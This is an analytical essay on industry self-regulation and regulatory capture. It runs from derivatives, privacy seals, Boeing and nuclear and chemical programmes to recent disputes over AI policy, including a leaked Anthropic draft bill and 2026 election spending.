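A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. By the early 1990s, banks and securities firms were selling large numbers of them outside any regulated exchange. In 1994, GAO recommended that Congress require federal regulation of the safety and soundness of all major dealers. That December, Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after losing $1.5 billion on derivatives, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*.

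Six of Wall Street's largest securities firms responded in March 1995 with a "Framework for Voluntary Oversight", in which they agreed to tighten their controls and report their risks to regulators. Lyon and Maxwell quote a newspaper report from that week, which described the plan as an effort "to head off legal restrictions". The firms would estimate those risks with their own computer models. The Los Angeles Times (1995) warned that such models had not always been accurate, and that several funds had lost heavily when interest rates jumped the year before.

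Four days after the announcement, members of the House Committee on Commerce (1995) wrote to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to commend the firms. A bill to regulate derivatives, H.R. 20, did not pass. Its sponsor later told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that industry and regulators had carried out the bill's main provisions on their own, and that the markets were sturdier as a result.

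GAO was less satisfied, and its follow-up report, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), found that many of its concerns remained valid. The next year, GAO told the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to set up a way to check that firms followed the framework's rules on sales. Officials held discussions with the dealers and planned to raise the subject again periodically, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. GAO closed its 1994 recommendation without action by Congress, explaining that the dealers' voluntary action, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had made legislation less urgent.

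Congress later moved further from regulation by putting most private derivatives beyond the CFTC's reach, in the law described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. In 1998, the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, had proposed reconsidering the rules for private derivatives, but other senior officials opposed her. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded in 1999 that legal uncertainty could discourage innovation and drive business abroad. It advised leaving sophisticated buyers without the protections that ordinary investors need, and nine trade groups endorsed its proposals, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

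In 2008, the insurer AIG nearly collapsed, largely because an affiliate had sold derivatives that insured other firms against losses on mortgage debt. The government's commitments to AIG reached about $182 billion. The majority of the official inquiry into the crisis called the 2000 law a key turning point. AIG was not one of the six firms in the voluntary framework. GAO's 1996 review had covered the need for federal oversight of dealers affiliated with insurance companies.

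The case that the 1995 framework pre-empted regulation is much stronger than the case that it caused the losses of 2008. Thirteen years separate the two, and regulators might have overlooked AIG even with the power to stop it. Many of the officials who opposed Born also sincerely believed that sophisticated traders could look after themselves. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a shared belief counts as capture only if firms deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit.

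### Online privacy

In 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed about 1,400 American websites. More than 85 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent said anything about how they used it. Companies offered to solve the problem themselves by publishing privacy policies and displaying seals, such as TRUSTe's, on sites that met a private standard. In 1999, the FTC told Congress that legislation was not yet appropriate.

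By 2000, 88 percent of sites in the FTC's random sample had at least one privacy statement, but only 20 percent even partly met all four of the FTC's principles (notice, choice, access and security), and only 8 percent displayed a seal. The commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Congress didn't pass one, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman withdrew the request in favour of enforcing existing law.

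As legislation became less likely, some of the private schemes weakened. The Network Advertising Initiative, which online advertisers founded in 2000, fell from twelve members to two within a few years, according to the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised to make. Firms with something to hide benefit most from a seal that is easy to get, and the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

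This history supports the prediction that firms relax when a law becomes less likely, but the terrorist attacks of September 2001 also changed Congress's priorities on privacy. Some of the advertisers that left the initiative had gone out of business in the dot-com crash.

The next serious pressure came from voters. Dickinson recounts how a property developer paid for a Californian ballot initiative on privacy, which the legislature could not have amended once it passed. Legislators rushed through their own law in 2018 to head it off, and technology companies tried to soften that law rather than defeat it. Dickinson presents this as an example of the risk of capture, but also says that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights and that nobody necessarily acted in bad faith. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that is weak capture at most. Californians approved a stricter privacy measure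 anyway in 2020.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying aircraft. A 2005 rule allowed it to delegate to whole company units, which chose and managed the staff involved. Boeing had engineers who knew its aircraft better than anyone in government, and the FAA had too few staff to check everything itself. In October 2018, after lobbying by Boeing and its trade association, Congress passed a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work.

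Later that month, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn did not know this and let Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation.

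Congressional investigators also found a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve those employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes, since flying became much safer during the decades the FAA practised it. Deceiving a regulator is also not quite the same as capturing one. The lobbying for the 2018 law is closer to capture, but it came too late to affect the MAX's certification in 2017. A regulator that relies on a company's tests needs enough expertise to notice when the company has left something out.

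### FTX's campaign for a federal bill

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, asked Congress for regulation. In August 2022, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would have made the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the main regulator of trading in the largest cryptocurrencies. Bankman-Fried supported the bill in public and in private meetings, and was one of the largest donors in that year's elections. Developers of decentralised exchanges, which run on software without a company in the middle, feared that the bill would impose duties that only firms like FTX could meet.

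FTX went bankrupt that November, and the bill died. Bankman-Fried had taken about $8 billion of customers' money, and prosecutors said he spent more than $100 million of it on political contributions. He later received a 25-year prison sentence.

The evidence of the industry's intent is good, but no law passed, so this was at most an attempt at capture. It is also unclear whether the bill was against the public interest, since it would have required exchanges to keep customers' money separate from their own, which FTX had failed to do. Bankman-Fried's support was poor evidence of the bill's merits, whether people took it as a sign of responsibility or, later, as proof that the bill was bad.

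### Nuclear operators and video games

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial reactor belongs to it. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other operators, visit and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives hear the grades in front of one another, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and fewer than one a year by the 2000s.

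Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from the idea that another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole nuclear industry. But Rees shows that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, needed help from the government. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the top executives left. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the industry's improvement wasn't due to INPO alone.

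Video game companies started rating their products in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games and a bill that gave the industry a year to create its own system. Console makers and most large shops refuse unrated games, and the industry's ratings board can fine publishers. The FTC tested the system by sending teenagers into shops. In 2000, 85 percent of them bought a game rated for people aged 17 and over. By 2013, 13 percent did, compared with 24 percent who got into an R-rated film.

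The ratings succeeded at a fairly easy task, because a board can watch a game before it goes on sale, a shop assistant can read the label, and a mistake rarely does serious harm. The FTC's figures measure whether shops obeyed the ratings, not whether the ratings protected children.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had an equally strong reason to protect its reputation. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, America's main chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours. At first, the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

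King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants owned by 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and type. Members were dirtier than average when they joined. Both groups became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

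Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later accounted for firms choosing whether to join, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. But a companion study by the same two economists found that membership cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by about 69 percent. The results may differ because accidents are expensive for the firm and obvious to its neighbours, while a member that pollutes slightly more than its rivals can still display the programme's logo.

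### Conditions for success

The schemes differed most in what happened to a firm that broke the rules.

| Scheme | Consequence of breaking the rules | Government's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives framework | No regular check on compliance | Encouraged it and dropped a proposed law | Reduced the urgency of regulation |
| Privacy seals | Loss of the seal | Could sue over broken promises | Few sites met the full standard |
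| INPO | Peer pressure and higher insurance costs | Could shut a plant | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Video game ratings | Fines and loss of sales | Threatened a law, then tested shops | Far fewer sales to teenagers |
| Responsible Care, early years | None in practice | Regulated pollution separately | Slower cuts in pollution, fewer accidents |

Sanctions also affect which firms join. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms in its industry. A forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules appeared to avoid this problem.

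Private bodies seldom punish their own members without outside pressure. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, reviews research on advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators enforced their rules aggressively only when they thought the government might step in. Ogus also describes the opposite danger, that a private body with real power over its industry will use it to exclude newcomers. Studies found that licensing by professional bodies raised the incomes of dentists, lawyers and opticians beyond what their training could explain. A self-regulator with the power to expel dangerous firms could also expel firms that charge less, which gives the government a second reason to supervise it.

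Customers can supply the pressure instead. In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Stephen Maurer argues that private standards work when a few big customers can insist on them and suppliers have such high fixed costs and thin profit margins that losing one buyer hurts them. Maurer credits private initiatives with reducing dolphin deaths by 97 percent worldwide, although American laws on tuna fishing and labelling also put pressure on the industry to reduce them. Shops and console makers had similar power over video game publishers.

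A shared reputation gives firms a reason to set up a scheme, but doesn't make them obey it. Even after Bhopal, early members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme lagged on pollution. Frontier AI companies also share a reputation, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules on all of them. But they have no body like INPO that can inspect every developer and raise its insurance costs. State laws now provide only part of the enforcement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission provided at Peach Bottom, because a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but can't shut the developer down.

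These cases are famous because something went very wrong or unusually well, so they can't show how often self-regulation fails or how often industries capture their regulators. They leave out the voluntary codes that worked without attracting attention and the ones that everyone forgot. Only the research on Responsible Care compares members with similar firms outside the scheme, and its results depend on whether one counts pollution or accidents. It is also impossible to know what Congress would have written in 1995 if the derivatives dealers had offered nothing. A better test would take every industry that faced a serious threat of regulation in a given period and compare those that regulated themselves with those that didn't.

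## Evidence of capture in AI policy

Both sides of the AI regulation dispute accuse each other of capture. Opponents of new laws say the leading laboratories want rules that shut out their rivals. Supporters say companies and investors block laws or weaken them until they have little effect. Three questions help to separate capture from ordinary advocacy: who drafted the text, who would bear its cost, and what the company would have wanted if it cared only about profit. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a company's staff may sincerely believe in a rule that also raises its profits. A request that would cost the company money is therefore more informative about its motives.

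### Altman's licensing proposal

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. Stigler thought control over entry was one of the favours industries wanted from the state, and OpenAI led the market at the time, so investors and open-source developers soon called the proposal regulatory capture.

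Altman was answering a senator's question about what rules he would make, so there was no draft to examine. OpenAI wrote the same month that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. That would have exempted most startups, but not one that was catching up with OpenAI. Waiting three months for a review would cost the $1.5 billion startup described earlier about $125 million. An established laboratory would also have to wait, but it could keep selling its previous model.

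Either profit or a fear of accidents could therefore explain the proposal. OpenAI's other lobbying is harder to explain as an attempt to profit by keeping rivals out. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which the company suggested that European regulators interpret their rules for general-purpose systems narrowly. A company that wanted regulation to keep rivals out would have had little reason to ask for less of it in Europe. In May 2025, when OpenAI had more competitors than in 2023, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The company's position seems to have followed the political mood in Washington more closely than its interest in keeping rivals out. Congress never created the agency, so the proposal did not lead to regulatory capture.

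### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that startups were among the company's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

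The cost of SB 53 falls mainly on Anthropic and other large developers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt startups. But the law might still help Anthropic against rivals its own size. Anthropic noted in its endorsement that the law would hold every covered model to practices the company already followed, so a competitor with a thinner safety policy, such as xAI, would have more to change.

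A company interested only in profit could have endorsed SB 53, since the law cost it little and improved its reputation. But it would also have considered the risk of annoying an administration that can restrict its sales. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or capture. Sacks also had interests, as a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology startups. That doesn't make him wrong, but the question of who gains applies to people who allege capture as well as to those they accuse.

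### What policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote the most careful study of industry influence on American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Like Carpenter and Moss, they count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public.

In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 anonymous interviews with experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They sought a range of political views but approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert looked at a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

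| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Decide which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research, or supply the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold unfavourable facts and publicise favourable ones | 9 |
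| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical expertise and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully and so weren't trying to protect a market. That argument has become much weaker since 2024. The other, an economist, said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This is still true, because the price of computing keeps out far more companies than a safety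 framework could.

A former congressional staffer gave a version of the capture charge that fits SB 53 better than Sacks's. The staffer said that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to reach the same level.

Several experts described companies setting the agenda through voluntary policies. By publishing documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, companies give officials a ready-made idea of what regulation should contain. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation is often beneficial. The same former staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, an argument outsiders nearly always lose. Officials still need those details. One way to tell expertise from capture is to check whether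 someone with no stake in the outcome can reproduce the company's figures.

Interviews with seventeen people can't establish how common any of these practices is, and they took place before the fight over SB 1047. Experts who had never worked inside a laboratory may also have had to guess at companies' motives. Other data give some support to the interviewees' worry about the volume of lobbying. According to a count the study cites, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

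### Comments on the public record

Federal agencies ask for written comments before making many decisions about AI, which gives companies a chance to flood officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* looked for signs of this in the comments on 40 federal requests that led to some government response. The researchers dropped form letters and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared a sample of its output with their own labels.

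In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Civil society groups also cited more than businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so some companies may leave the detailed argument to the associations that represent them.

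The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health policy, but they found no reliable difference. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of self-citation, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

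The study calls civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the range of options officials consider, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. A count of citations doesn't justify those labels. A campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support one policy, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't record which policies the comments favoured. They also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a decision. A public comment is also one of the less worrying ways to influence officials, because everyone knows who wrote it and opponents can reply.

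### Capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and news reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common patterns were arguments that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and companies breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

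This is good evidence that the companies press such arguments in public, but it doesn't show that governments gave way. A company that says a rule will stifle innovation fits one of the patterns whether or not the claim is true and whether or not the rule passes. By the stricter definition that Wei and colleagues use, many of the 249 cases would be attempts at influence rather than capture. News articles also overrepresent conflict, because a reporter is more likely to write about a company that fights a rule than about one that quietly helps an agency fix a mistake in it.

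The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the AI industry shares many features that made other industries prone to capture, and that people who want safety regulation should therefore take the risk seriously. The warning applies equally to rules that shut out rivals and rules that are too weak.

### Diluted laws in the American states

According to CSIS, the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. This could be because companies weakened the legislation, but the stricter bills may simply have lacked votes.

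New York provides the clearest comparison because its legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul then required an amendment that cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Large developers bore less of the cost under the amended act, and a company interested only in profit would have welcomed the change.

But the amendment also brought the act closer to California's law, so companies face fewer differences between states, and its revenue threshold helped smaller firms. To prove capture, one would have to show that the governor's office cut the penalties because companies asked it to, and that the lower penalties were too small to deter violations. The second claim may be easier to prove than the first, since the new maximum of $1 million for a first violation is only 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

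### Lobbying over the European code of practice

In Europe, the lobbying began while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two others mentioned the French startup Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Mistral was much smaller than its American rivals, so a company that the burden argument is meant to protect was trying to weaken the rules.

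An interviewee also noted that 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. The figure measures access, and companies had more reason than anyone else to ask for meetings about a law that would regulate them.

The code of practice was the next target. Independent experts led its drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025, with contributions from about 1,000 participants. Model developers attended separate workshops with the experts. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that civil society had no equivalent access. The third draft, published that March, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to those they might consider, and campaigners blamed industry pressure.

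The experts, not the companies, drafted the code. They had a reason to talk to developers separately, since only developers had run the tests that the code would require. There is also a reasonable case for no longer requiring developers to assess the risk of discrimination, because that risk doesn't depend on a model's size. A small program that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. But the change saved developers money, and the people who might suffer discrimination were not in the workshops.

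Minutes of the workshops would help to show whether a change followed a technical objection that outside researchers shared, in which case the companies were supplying expertise, or a threat not to sign, in which case they were using their bargaining power. They had plenty of bargaining power because the code was voluntary and the Commission would have been embarrassed if no large developer had signed it. Meta still refused to sign, so the drafters evidently didn't give every company what it wanted.

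### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Four months earlier, the company had called publicly for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. The leaked draft is unusually good evidence because it shows what Anthropic asked for when it did not expect the public to read the text.

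In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluation of frontier models. They differ most in who can evaluate a model and who can stop it.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | The largest developers must use an organization that the government has licensed |
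| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Overrides frontier laws, and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Overrides frontier laws |

Under Anthropic's draft, a laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also proposes competing private bodies, but the government would authorise and oversee them to prevent a race to the bottom. Competition is a problem mainly because the draft left out that supervision and did not let Commerce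 add standards for evaluators later.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the campaign group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

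*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft bill put the company's public framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what it would look like, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended judicial review as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody could use the power when it was needed. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

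Cimino had compared the blocking power to emergency orders over workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had criticised the draft when it leaked, was not satisfied. He answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

It is unclear how the draft would affect the government's national security powers and export controls. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said the draft would not replace those powers or controls. Both statements could be accurate if restricting who may receive a model doesn't count as suspending it. The distinction matters a great deal to Anthropic because export controls took two of its models off the market in June.

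Anthropic staff drafted the text, though at the request of some congressional offices. In December, Amodei said that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Legislators often ask interest groups for draft language, and confidential drafts are normal in lobbying, but confidentiality prevents opponents from pointing out what is missing. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework in June, so Khan (2026) could examine it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

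The public would bear the harm from a weak audit or a slow court. A company that cared only about profit would want lenient evaluators, a judge between itself and the government, and relief from state laws, and the draft offered all three. In June, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Investors dislike the idea that an official could withdraw a company's main product overnight.

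But such a company would have been less likely to include the provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research, which Hashim considers better than their equivalents in the FRONTIER Act. Fear of an arbitrary government is also a reasonable motive, which smaller developers might share. The draft looks like self-interested advocacy with some sincere safety policy in it. It is much stronger evidence for the charge that companies dilute rules than for Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants to shut out startups, because self-certified audits would be cheaper for everyone.

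The same questions apply to the FRONTIER Act. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one sponsor credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text, and another says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. These are the sponsors' own descriptions, but other evidence supports them. Industry groups opposed the draft the bill grew out of, which suggests they didn't write it. Bullock also objected to that draft, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), because it would override state laws, so his criticism of Anthropic's version wasn't simply loyalty to Anthropic's competitor.

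### Money in the 2026 elections

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would give money to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later became main backers of Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wanted a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such an attack can discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills even if the target wins.

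Its opponents organised around Public First, which two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February 2026, the largest known contribution on the pro-regulation side at the time and about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised the year before.

The donors to Leading the Future would also profit from what they were asking for, since lighter rules reduce costs for AI companies and the funds that invest in them. That is consistent with capture, and with an honest belief that state laws hurt startups. But Bores's bill exempted small developers from its heaviest duties, so concern for startups is not a very convincing reason to target him first. Anthropic was paying to elect people who might regulate it, which is harder to explain by profit alone. It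 could still gain if they passed a law close to its own practice, and the leaked draft gives some idea of what it would have asked them for.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but this is little help in judging which side's money worked, because both networks supported candidates from both parties. Counting each network's winners wouldn't help much either, since political groups like to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Congress's votes on federal override and on powers to block a model will be more useful evidence. If members who received the money vote differently from similar members who did not, and especially if they change positions they held before the campaign, the donations may have influenced their votes.
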